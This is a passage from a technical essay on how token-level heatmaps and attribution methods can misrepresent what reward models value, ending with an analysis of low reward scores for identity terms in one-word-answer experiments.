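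This ambiguity is mostly harmless for training a policy, because rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same best policy. It matters when the reward is used as an explanation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw this distinction for methods that infer goals from behaviour. An inferred reward can be good enough for imitating an agent without capturing the agent's goals. A heatmap presented as a picture of a model's preferences is meant to explain the model, so the ambiguity fully applies to it.

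### The salary heatmap

The best-known heatmap of this kind, in *From r to Q*, shows an accurate summary of a post about a job offer beside a copy with two planted errors, the 250k offer and the management position. Its colours compare each token's probability under a model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries with its probability under the fine-tuned model that training started from. *From r to Q* concludes that the trained model identified the errors and gave the other tokens similar values in both versions.

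Comparing two nearly identical summaries helps separate the effect of an edit from log-ratios that would be unusual in any summary. For instance, training may have changed how often the model uses commas. A comma could then look like a mistake in a single heatmap, but in a pair it has roughly the same colour in both. The pair therefore helps show what the edit changed, for example that replacing "38k" with "250k" changed the log-ratio there but had little effect elsewhere.

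However, part of the similarity is automatic, because a token's log-ratio depends only on the prompt and the tokens up to that point. The two summaries are identical through "was offered", so their log-ratios must be the same up to there. Only the tokens after the first error can show whether its effect stays local. The team reports that these tokens kept reasonable values and that the second error stood out despite the first.

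The pair doesn't explain why the colour changed. An offer of 250k contradicts the post, but it is also an unusual number for a post of this kind, and training may have changed the probability of large salaries in general. Editing the post as well, so that 250k was the correct figure, could have separated these explanations. If the token's colour had stayed the same after that edit, the colour would not depend on accuracy.

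Even the direction of the effect is unclear. According to the caption, darker tokens have higher values and the errors are highlighted. If the highlighted tokens are the dark ones, training raised the probability of the false details relative to the rest of the summary, which is the opposite of what should happen if the model learned to avoid errors. If they are the light ones, the result is as expected.

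The evidence is three examples. Besides the salary post, the appendix has a runner's post with a planted "busted knee" and a question about video cameras with a planted "iPhone". In each case the researchers judged by eye that the model had found the error, and reported that it also ranked the two summaries correctly. They did not report how often this happens, and they called for larger studies.

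### Later tests of token credit

Credit assignment means working out which parts of a response deserve the credit or blame for its overall result. DPO did this less well in another example, from *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). On a pair of responses the model had not trained on, the token rewards were almost uniform, although a few wrong tokens, such as "13", got lower values. The paper proposes a rival method whose heatmap looked better on the same pair, so the choice of example may not be neutral.

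*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports measurements from the paired design, using one model under two prompts instead of a model before and after DPO. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a user profile, such as "vegetarian", and compared its token probabilities with those for an empty profile. They then replaced a word that conflicted with the profile with one that fitted it, such as "chicken" with "tofu", and measured how much the log-ratio changed at each position. In the main table's four examples, the changes at the replaced words were 1.8 to 4.3 standard deviations above the sentence average.

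That is weaker evidence than it sounds. As in the salary example, the tokens before the replaced word cannot change, which lowers the average. The replaced position is also the only one where the measure compares two different words, so a large change there is likely whatever the model has learned. Because the researchers used the absolute size of the change, the result doesn't show whether the profile favoured the word that fitted it.

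Tests against labelled errors give clearer evidence. ProcessBench is a benchmark of step-by-step mathematical solutions, with the first wrong step labelled in each faulty one. A model must identify that step or report that the solution has no error. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so it is low if either is low.

*SCAN* (2025) includes results for EurusPRM-Stage2, a 7-billion-parameter log-ratio model. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), this model gets its step rewards from training on labels for whole responses. The table compares it with a model of similar size trained on human labels for individual steps.

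| Test | Log-ratio model | Model trained on step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing the best of eight solutions | 69.2% | 69.3% |
| F1 for locating errors | 31.3 | 56.5 |
| Correct school-level solutions recognized as correct | 44.0% | 95.3% |
| Correct olympiad-level solutions recognized as correct | 18.0% | 87.3% |

The two models were equally good at choosing whole solutions, but this test is not very sensitive, because taking the most common answer without any reward model already gave 68.7%. The log-ratio model was far worse at locating errors, mainly because of false alarms. It reported an error in more than half of the correct school-level solutions and in over 80% of the correct olympiad-level ones. A heatmap from such a model would therefore mark many steps in correct solutions as suspicious.

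The problem seems to come more from the training than from the formula. Gao and colleagues compared DPO with a method that uses the same log-ratios but trains them at every token. At each token, this method trains the average log-ratio so far to be clearly positive if the solution turns out correct and clearly negative if it doesn't. This requires no labels for individual steps.

| Base model | Best-of-N accuracy, DPO | Best-of-N accuracy, trained at every token | Error-location F1, DPO | Error-location F1, trained at every token |
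|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3% | 28.1% | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7% | 46.8% | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7% | 8.6% | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9% | 20.7% | 31.9 | 38.3 |

The new training helped a little with choosing whole solutions and much more with locating errors, except in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the gain was only about three points. Some of DPO's weakness may come from a change of format, because the models learned from solutions whose steps carried labels such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY", while ProcessBench solutions are laid out differently.

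These benchmarks label whole steps, and adding up the log-ratios within a step can hide errors at single tokens. A heatmap scores individual tokens, so testing it requires a label for each token. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) runs this kind of test on a detector trained specifically to find false tokens in mathematical answers. The detector achieved an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 on four benchmarks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5.

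A heatmap can mislead even when its scores have an AUROC of 0.9, because errors are rare. Suppose 20 tokens in a text of 1,000 are false, and the heatmap marks 80% of the false tokens and 15% of the correct ones in dark red. These rates are compatible with an AUROC of about 0.9, but only 16 of the 163 dark red tokens would be false. The paper therefore also measures how many of the marked tokens are errors. A claim that a log-ratio heatmap finds mistakes would need both this measurement and the AUROC for the log-ratios themselves.

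### Colours that change during training

A heatmap also depends on which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) it is made from. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,000 examples, saved 15 checkpoints, and tracked the log-ratios in 200 texts. When they ranked tokens by the absolute value of the log-ratio, only 56% of the top tokens were the same early and late in training.

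The plots in the study use the top 20% of tokens. Chance would give an overlap of about 20%, so the early ranking did contain information about the later one. But many of the most strongly coloured tokens would differ between heatmaps from the two stages, even though the text, the reference policy and the training data were the same.

The log-ratio varied most over the later checkpoints where the reference policy was uncertain about the next token. Across positions, the correlation between this uncertainty and the variance of the log-ratio was 0.86. A strong colour is therefore less reliable on a word that had many plausible alternatives than on one that was almost inevitable. Comparing heatmaps from several late checkpoints would show which colours are stable.

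Earlier work had found that log-ratios can give great weight to punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reflects an early stage of training rather than a permanent flaw, because the ranking gradually stabilizes. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and they did not check it against labelled errors.

They did show that the log-ratios are useful for training. Their method weights each token in the DPO loss based on the size of its log-ratio and the reference policy's uncertainty, and updates the weights during training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 40.8% to 50.6%, but the average score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Fixed weights gave only 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2, but the researchers had frozen them after a short warm-up, when the log-ratios were still far from settled.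 The gain shows that extra training on tokens with large log-ratios improves results on some tests, which could be true even if many of those tokens were already good.

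## Token heatmaps made from scalar reward models

A scalar reward model returns one number for a complete response, so a heatmap needs a separate method to assign a value to each token. Researchers score the response as it grows, change a token and score the result, or trace the score back through the network to each token. These methods can produce different heatmaps for the same response and reward model.

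### Differences between prefix scores

A reward model normally applies its output layer only at the last token. It can also apply this layer at any earlier token, where the hidden state encodes only the text up to that point. One pass over a response can therefore give a score for every prefix, and a heatmap can colour each token by how much adding it changed the score.

Suppose a user asks whether raw chicken is safe to eat, and the response is "It is not safe". The table uses invented scores, first unchanged and then with an offset of −30.

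| Text scored | Score | Change | Score with offset | Change with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −1.0 | | −31.0 | |
| "It" | −1.4 | −0.4 | −31.4 | −0.4 |
| "It is" | −1.1 | +0.3 | −31.1 | +0.3 |
| "It is not" | 0.9 | +2.0 | −29.1 | +2.0 |
| "It is not safe" | 1.5 | +0.6 | −28.5 | +0.6 |
| The same, plus the end marker | 2.6 | +1.1 | −27.4 | +1.1 |

The changes add up to 3.6, which is the last score minus the first, 2.6 − (−1.0). The scores in between cancel, and so does the offset.

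This only works if there is a score to subtract from the first token's. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) uses the same differences but sets the score of an empty response to zero, so the first token's number is its whole prefix score, including any offset. In the example, "It" would get −1.4 without the offset and −31.4 with it. With the offset, the first word of any answer to this prompt would probably be dark red.

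The end marker accounts for 1.1 of the 3.6 points, but a heatmap that shows only the words leaves it out. Nikulkov often found a large jump at this marker, even in models trained to have smooth prefix scores. Until the marker appears, the response can still go wrong. For example, "Rome" correctly names Italy's capital, but the response could continue as "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia.

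### Why training leaves prefix scores free

If "It is not" scored −2.1 instead of 0.9, the number for "not" would fall from +2.0 to −1.0, turning it red in the heatmap, and the number for "safe" would rise from +0.6 to +3.6. But the complete response would still score 2.6, and labelers compare complete responses, so no preference pair could be evidence against the new scores. This is another example of potential shaping, with the prefix scores as potentials.

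*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses may assign any value to a partial one. The proof writes the score of each prefix as the sum of its tokens' rewards. Training determines only the total for a complete response, which gives one equation for all its unknown token rewards. The rewards (0, 0, 3) and (2, −3, 4) from the potential-shaping example have the same total, but their prefix scores are 0, 0, 3 and 2, −1, 3.

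The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network uses the same weights at every position, so its prefix scores might still be sensible. Prompt offsets can similarly carry information that didn't come from the labels. Only tests on unfinished responses can show whether the prefix scores are sensible.

### Tests on unfinished responses

Rashid and colleagues asked two people to compare 40 pairs of summaries. They shortened the summaries in a quarter of the pairs to 25% of their length, in a quarter to 50% and in a quarter to 75%, and left the rest complete. The reward model agreed with the people on 80% of the complete pairs but on 43% to 50% of the shortened ones. This is weak evidence by itself because there were about ten pairs per length.

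Nikulkov ran a much larger test with seven ordinary reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They ordered 84% to 94% of pairs correctly when given complete responses, but only 48% to 60% when given the first half of each response, where guessing would give 50%. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the score typically changed by about 2 points from one token to the next, so a heatmap would have strong colours almost everywhere. Models that Nikulkov trained to have meaningful prefix scores ordered 58% to 89% of the half-response pairs correctly, so the first halves did contain usable evidence.

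*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a more favourable result. In a test of 50 prompts and one reward model, scores after the first block of tokens had a correlation of 0.51 with the final scores, rising to 0.97 by the third block. If the test pooled scores from different prompts, part of the correlation comes from each prompt's offset, which an opening shares with the finished response.

Some of the disagreement may be about what a prefix score should measure. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut pairs of responses to the same length and scored them with a reward model. The opening of the preferred response scored higher only 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens. But the scores agreed more than 65% of the time with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judgments of the openings alone. An ordinary reward model's score may therefore reflect the quality of the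 fragment, while the reader of a heatmap assumes it predicts the quality of the full response.

Prefix scores can still help generate text. In reward-guided generation, a reward model scores several candidates for each next token, and the software combines these scores with the language model's probabilities. Rashid and colleagues tried this on Reddit summaries and had a separate reward model score the results. Summaries generated without guidance averaged −0.11, and those guided by a reward model trained on complete responses averaged 1.57. This suggests that the guiding model's prefix scores were far from arbitrary, although some of the gain may come from always taking the best candidate instead of sampling. A reward model also trained on prefixes did better, averaging 2.06 with the same selection rule. On a dialogue task, the two guiding models were nearly tied.

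### Giving prefix scores a meaning

The simplest remedy is to train on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a pair to the same length and give the resulting prefixes the same preference label as the full responses. With unlimited data, the gap between two prefix scores then gives the probability that a response with the first prefix beats a response with the second. That probability depends on which continuations are in the dataset. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small counterexample in which the best response shares its prefix with two poor ones. That prefix wins one comparison and loses two, so the model learns to score it below another prefix that cannot lead to the best response.

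Nikulkov instead trains each prefix score to predict the model's own score for the finished response. Ideally, a prefix's score equals the average final score over all the ways the text might continue. In one example, a response listed the first Fibonacci numbers but put 10 where 8 belonged. The ordinary model's prefix scores were noisy throughout, while the score from Nikulkov's model dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. When the answer to the question about Italy's capital was "It is Rome", the score fell over "It is" and rose at "Rome". The fall reflects a preference for direct answers, but a reader who saw "It is" marked in red could easily mistake the phrase for an error.

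A prefix can also get the score of its best possible completion, as the 2025 paper proposes. The paper's model scores every possible next token at once, so training can pull each prefix's score towards the highest next-token score. In an example that extends one from the paper, opening A leads to responses scoring 6 or −6 with equal probability, opening B always leads to a response scoring 4, and the language model chooses each opening half the time.

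| Rule for scoring prefixes | Before the choice | After A | After B | Colour of A | Colour of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average completion | 2 | 0 | 4 | red (−2) | green (+2) |
| Best completion | 6 | 6 | 4 | white (0) | red (−2) |

The final scores are the same in both rows, but the colours give opposite impressions of which opening is better. Under the best-completion rule, no token can be green, since a token can only keep the best ending available or rule it out. Developers who use a reward model to search for the best answer have reason to choose this rule. The average depends on what a particular language model is likely to write, so it changes when that model changes.

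*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats a model's score after each reasoning step as the probability of eventual success given everything so far, not as a rating of that step alone. A correct step can therefore have a low score if it follows a fatal mistake.

Even when a model is trained to score prefixes, its scores locate errors imperfectly. On the ProcessBench test of finding the first wrong step, Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 44.9 after training on mathematics and 23.7 after training on general preference pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 73.5.

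### Removing or replacing a token

A more direct approach is to change a token in the finished response, score the result, and subtract the new score from the original. The difference is the token's value in the heatmap. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) lists several versions, including occlusion, which masks or replaces a token, and ReAgent, which substitutes plausible alternatives.

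Each version needs a baseline text for comparison. In the chicken example, the complete response scored 2.6. The table shows how different replacements for "not" might change that score, again using invented numbers.

| Replacement for "not" | New text | New score | Number for "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "It is safe" | −3.0 | +5.6 |
| A blank | "It is ___ safe" | 0.4 | +2.2 |
| "never" | "It is never safe" | 2.4 | +0.2 |
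| "definitely not" | "It is definitely not safe" | 3.1 | −0.5 |

The same word is deep green, pale green, almost white or slightly red, depending on the row. Every row is correct, because each shows a different comparison. Deleting "not" reverses the advice, while replacing it with "never" tests only the wording. The offset cancels in every row because each color shows a difference between two scores.

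Deleting a word or replacing it with a blank often produces text unlike anything in the preference data. If the change breaks the sentence's grammar, the score may fall for that reason, whatever the word meant. Substituting a word that reads fluently avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the replacement.

Changing one token at a time can also hide the importance of words that have similar effects. Suppose "No, never" scores 3.0, "No" and "Never" each score 2.5 alone, and an empty response scores −1.0. Removing either word lowers the score by only 0.5, so both look unimportant, but removing both lowers it by 4.0. Shapley values, which the SHAP method estimates, account for this by averaging a token's effect over all possible orders of adding the tokens. Whichever word comes first adds 3.5 and the other adds 0.5, so each gets 2.0, and the total is the full 4.0. A response of only 20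 tokens has about a million possible subsets, so in practice the software estimates the values from a sample. LIME, a related method, scores many variants with tokens missing and fits a linear formula with one coefficient per token.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies SHAP and LIME to reward models. Its heatmap shows positive contributions in red and negative ones in blue, so a reader used to seeing bad words in red would read it backwards.

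They also converted the contributions into positive shares that add up to 1 and divided the reward model's score among the tokens accordingly. That brings back the problem of the arbitrary zero. Suppose three tokens contribute 1, 0 and −1, which gives them shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the response scores 4, they receive 2.7, 1.0 and 0.4 points. If we subtract 8 from every response's score, this response scores −4 and the tokens receive −2.7, −1.0 and −0.4, so the most helpful token looks the worst.

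### Gradients and attention

Changing every token separately is slow, so some methods estimate the effects from a single pass. A gradient measures how fast the score changes with small changes to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Input-times-gradient multiplies this rate by the embedding to estimate how much the score would change if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the score changes at a constant rate along the way.

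The baseline is a string of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. The assumption that the score changes in a straight line can also be badly wrong. For example, if a response contains three warnings, slightly weakening one may barely change the score, even though removing all three would lower it sharply.

Tests of these methods also need a baseline. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a study of language models, replaces the embeddings of the tokens a method ranks as most important with zeros and measures how far the probability of the correct next token drops. A method that uses zeros as its baseline may have an advantage in this test over one that uses plausible replacement words.

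Attention weights show how much the network draws on each earlier token when it processes the last one. The ABC method divides the final score among the tokens in proportion to these weights. Since the weights are never negative, every token gets the same sign as the total. If red marks negative values and green marks positive ones, a response that scores −9 would be entirely red, darkest on the token with the most attention. Adding 20 to all of the model's scores would turn the response entirely green.

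*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) points out that ABC assumes a reward model trained on whole responses can already weigh the importance of single tokens. Nikulkov tested this assumption by applying ABC to the mathematics model described above. ABC achieved an F1 of 24.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 44.9 for the same model's prefix scores.

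### Attribution to parts of the network

Other methods divide the score among parts of the network instead of among words. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds a list of numbers to the hidden state. The final score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so it splits exactly into one contribution per block, plus contributions from the starting embedding and a constant. If the weights are (2, −1) and two blocks add (1, 0) and (0.5, 2), their contributions are 2 and −1.

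*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, builds on this calculation. Nadaf applied it to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs for each that covered helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In both models, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three larger categories.

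Nadaf then compared these contributions with activation patching, which replaces a block's output with its output for the other response in the pair and measures how the score changes. If the blocks with the largest contributions also affect the score most, the two methods should rank the blocks similarly. The table shows the rank correlation between them, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

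| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Mean | −0.26 | −0.03 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block contributed the most, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first block changed the score by 30 points. According to Nadaf, this is because other paths through the network can compensate for a late block, while everything downstream depends on the early ones.

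This comparison used only six pairs, one per category and model, so the evidence is weaker than the 695 pairs suggest. The two methods also measure different things. A contribution is only what a block adds directly at the last token, while patching replaces the block's output at every token. And 30 points is almost five times the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in that category, so the patch may have put the network into a state that no real text would produce. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that patching results in general depend on what one swaps in and which output one measures. Still, these results don't support treating a large contribution as a cause.

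By the last layer, the hidden state at the final token combines information from the whole response, and the split by block does not show which words that information came from.

### Sparse features

Blocks are hard to interpret, so researchers also split the hidden state into features, which are patterns that ideally correspond to recognizable concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of thousands of features and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. A feature's contribution to the score is its strength in the text times the weight the output layer gives it. The autoencoder does not reproduce the hidden state perfectly, so these contributions normally only approximately add up to the score.

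*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) removes this approximation by building the autoencoder into the reward model. The model discards the later layers and computes the score directly from the features at the last token. GPT-4o generated descriptions of the features from texts in which they were active. One feature, for calculations and programming, has a positive weight.

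The feature affects the model's preference between responses only if it is stronger in one than in another. Every answer to a programming question may activate it about equally, which would raise all their scores together as part of the prompt's offset, so its weight doesn't mean that the model favours programming.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) looks for such differences. It adds up each feature's strength over the chosen responses in a safety dataset and, separately, over the rejected ones, then divides the difference between the two totals by their sum plus a constant. The constant keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rates the features with the largest differences for relevance to safety, and the team keeps 32 of the 16,384 features. This shows which features accompany people's choices, but not that the reward model's score depends on them.

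Removing a feature inside the network and scoring the response again can show how that feature affects the score. Researchers tried this with sparse autoencoders on six layers of an older reward model with about 7 billion parameters. They shortlisted 300 features with a gradient method and then removed them one at a time. Removing a feature that was active on the phrase "I don't know" raised the score of a preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's score unchanged.

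They also edited responses by hand. Adding the unhelpful phrase "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Removing four features connected with the phrase eliminated the whole increase when the answer read "The capital of France is Paris", and much of it when the answer read "France's capital is Paris".

In the public discussion of this work, one reader asked whether the features had revealed anything that people couldn't find by reading high-scoring responses and changing them. The lead researcher replied that features help isolate an edit's effect, because shortening a response, for example, may also remove its final punctuation. But the researcher was unsure which edit corresponds to removing a feature. If a feature detects exclamation marks, one could delete the mark or replace it with a full stop. Another reader suggested that the invented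 responses might show only how the model handles unfamiliar text, and that its scores for ordinary responses might rest on subtler features.

### What each kind of map can support

Replacing a token with a fluent alternative is the only one of these methods that directly compares the scores of two complete, readable responses. The other methods are mostly useful for deciding which replacements to try.

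| Map | What a strong colour or large number supports |
|---|---|
| Prefix scores, ordinary reward model | Little, unless tests on unfinished responses show that the scores are informative |
| Prefix scores, model trained for them | The predicted outcome changed at this token, under the chosen rule for completions |
| Removal or replacement | This particular edit changes the score by this amount |
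| Gradient | A small change to this token's embedding would affect the score |
| Attention | The network drew heavily on this token, for better or worse |
| Contributions of blocks | This block adds directly to the score at the last token |
| Sparse features | This pattern adds to the score, and removing it tests whether the score depends on it |

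## From a low score to a claim about values or harm

People who read a reward model's scores often want to know what the model favours, or what an assistant trained with it will do. In an experiment by Christian and colleagues on one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model gave "homosexuals" a score of −11.31. A reader might conclude from this score that an assistant trained with the model will treat gay people as harmful.

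The conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The score is low.
2. A low score means that the answer is worse than the relevant alternatives.
3. The answer is worse because it is harmful, not because it is off-topic or malformed.
4. The result would be the same with other wordings of the question and the answer.
5. A policy trained with the reward model disvalues whatever the reward model scores low.

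### Low on which scale

A score of −11.31 would be unusually high for GRM-Llama3-8B, another reward model by the same developer, whose scores for these one-word answers averaged −14.2. The scale of the scores also differs between models. Nadaf found that the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 4 to 10 points for a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 points for ArmoRM.

Ranks solve this problem because the same model scored all the answers to the same question. The model in the example, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and only one scored lower than "homosexuals".

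The exact order at the bottom means much less. The published scores there come in steps of one sixteenth of a point, and the 22 lowest tokens lie within 0.75 points of one another. The only token below "homosexuals" is ".assertFalse", a command from software tests, at −11.44. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap implies people would prefer "homosexuals" in just 53% of comparisons. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, "pathologist" (−9.25) is one step above "killers" (−9.31).

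### Worse than which alternatives

Nobody chooses the competing answers in a complete ranking of single tokens, so nobody can pick them to make one word look bad. But most of the competitors are fragments that no one would give as an answer. To learn whether a reward model disfavours gay people, a researcher would compare "homosexuals" with "heterosexuals", and the ranking includes "heterosexuals" only if the vocabulary has it as one token.

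The data do allow some comparisons between groups. For each token, Christian and colleagues added its scores as an answer to "the best thing ever" and to "the worst thing ever", then listed the tokens with the lowest sums. For GRM-Gemma2-2B, the list includes "Jews", "Africans", "Asians" and "Hispanics", but also "Germans" and "Whites". This model gave low scores to the names of ethnic groups generally, although "Jews" had the lowest sum of all. The list for GRM-Llama3.2-3B is more one-sided. It includes "Jews", "Muslims", "Mexicans" and several words for gay people, but no ethnic majority.

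Reward model scores also differ less among bad answers than among good ones. In GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the highest-scoring token, "freedom", is 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the lowest is 2.9 below it. Christian and colleagues checked this pattern with words that experts had rated for emotional tone. In eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with tone among positive words than among negative ones.

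### Comparison with human rankings

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with human rankings from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among some 7,500 items. The reward models scored these items as answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

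The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.29 between a reward model and the users (agreement on about 65% of pairs) and 0.55 between two reward models (about 78%). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but GRM-Llama3-8B ranked "Sports bra" first and ArmoRM the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

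Agreement between the models and the users was weakest for the items the users ranked lowest. τ was 0.19 among the users' 100 highest items and 0.08, which is close to chance, among their 100 lowest. The users ranked "The Holocaust" last, while most of the models placed it considerably higher.

The table shows some of the largest disagreements.

| Item | Users' rank | Average rank across the models |
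|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

"Black people" fell by almost 6,400 places, which is a serious warning sign that doesn't depend on any model's zero or unit. But "Electronics" also fell by almost 3,900 places, so a large drop is not by itself evidence of prejudice. The users were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could ask for more context. They also ranked the things themselves, while the reward models scored answers to a question.

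### Harmful, off-topic or malformed

The lowest-scoring answers differ greatly between models. GRM-Gemma2-2B's are mostly slurs, profanity and words for violence. GRM-Llama3.2-3B's are mostly pieces of computer code, although the same developer made both models. QRM-Gemma-2-27B's include "airlines" and "semesters", ArmoRM's include both "Democrats" and "Republicans", and QRM-Llama3.1-8B's include the Persian words for "countries" and "skin". Few of these words are harmful, but all are poor answers to the question.

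Christian and colleagues suggest that low scores for violent words come from training for harmlessness and low scores for code come from training for helpfulness. We can't tell from a word's score alone which of these applies. "Pathologist" could be near "killers" because of its association with death, or because it is a strange answer.

Reversing the question helps to separate these explanations. If a low score for "the greatest thing ever" meant that the reward model treated something as bad, that thing should score well as "the worst thing ever". Words such as "war", "cancer", "murder" and "abuse" did. When the researchers subtracted each token's "worst" score from its "best" score, such words had the lowest results in all ten models, and no identity group was among those lowest results.

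The identity terms scored low on both questions, as did many code fragments. A search for low-scoring two-token answers on GRM-Gemma2-2B, done by repeatedly swapping tokens to lower the score, gave the same result. It ended on a code fragment followed by "Jews" for both "the greatest thing ever" (−11.2) and "the worst thing ever" (−11.9), though the code fragments differed.

The scores therefore look more like avoidance than condemnation. Some avoidance is reasonable, since an assistant should not name an ethnic group as either the greatest or the worst thing ever. But identity terms occur disproportionately often in the unsafe responses that labelers reject, so Christian and colleagues suspect that a reward model may learn to penalize the terms themselves. Hate-speech detectors have similarly flagged harmless sentences that contain the word "Muslim". Such a penalty could make an assistant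 reluctant to mention some groups at all, which the researchers call "linguistic erasure".

Reasonable caution and erasure would produce the same results on these two questions, but different results on a question whose answer should include a group's name, such as one about the victims of a persecution.

### Other wordings of the question and the answer

Replacing "greatest" with "best" made little difference to the scores. How the answer is written matters more. GRM-Gemma2-2B scored "LOVE" 0.28 points higher than "Love", over four times the gap between "pathologist" and "killers".

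Common words also tend to score higher than rare ones. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with word frequencies in British English and found that more frequent words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten models for "the greatest thing" and in seven for "the worst thing". Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could explain the first result, so they repeated the analysis controlling for emotional tone. The effect remained in five models for "greatest" and appeared in eight for "worst". A rare word such as "pathologist" may therefore score lower because it is rare, regardless of its meaning.

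Familiarity affects longer responses too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models, and warns that they may reward familiar phrasing instead of quality. An answer with good content could then score low because its style is unfamiliar.

Wording matters especially for identity terms. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave −9.25 to a plural noun for Black people that many readers find offensive, so that score could reflect the choice of noun more than the group it names. The EloEverything test used the ordinary phrase "Black people" and the average rank was still very low, so the two results together are better evidence than either alone.

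The table separates the claims about identity groups that these rankings establish from those that need more evidence.

| Claim | What the rankings show | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| One model ranked "homosexuals" second from last as an answer to "the greatest thing ever" | True as stated | Nothing |
| On average, the ten models rank "Black people" far below where EloEverything's users do | True as stated | A representative sample, if the claim is about people in general |
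| Reward models rank minorities below majorities | Mixed evidence, since "Germans" and "Whites" also score low in one model | Matched pairs that differ only in the group they mention |
| Reward models treat these groups as bad things | The results for "the worst thing ever" count against it | Questions and answers in which condemnation and avoidance would lead to different scores |
| Assistants trained with these models will avoid or demean the groups | Nothing direct | Tests of policies trained with these models |

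### A stronger test of inherited values

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by mostly the same team, addresses several of these weaknesses. It covers the same ten reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, but analyzes broad categories of words instead of single tokens.

The words came from two lists that psychologists had compiled and validated for studying human values. One separates agency, or individual goals ("success", "skills"), from communion, or relationships ("love", "friends"). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each model and question, the researchers took the median rank of the words in a category so that one odd score could not determine the result.

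Half of the 54 questions were positive. Each combined one of three adjectives ("greatest", "best" or "most good"), one of three endings ("ever", "in the world" or "of all time") and one of three ways of asking for a one-word answer. The other half were negative versions, such as "the most terrible thing in the world".

For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the negative questions, both differences reversed, as they had for the language models' log-probabilities.

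Models built on Gemma ranked care words higher for positive questions and lower for negative ones, as a difference in values would predict. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction for both kinds of question, so they are weaker evidence about values. Fairness words showed no clear difference for negative questions.

The differences between agency and communion were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a result from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 62% of the time. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, models built on Llama averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while models built on Gemma averaged 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models had more agency words than the Gemma-based models, but it would be wrong to say that they value agency more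 than communion, at least on this measure.

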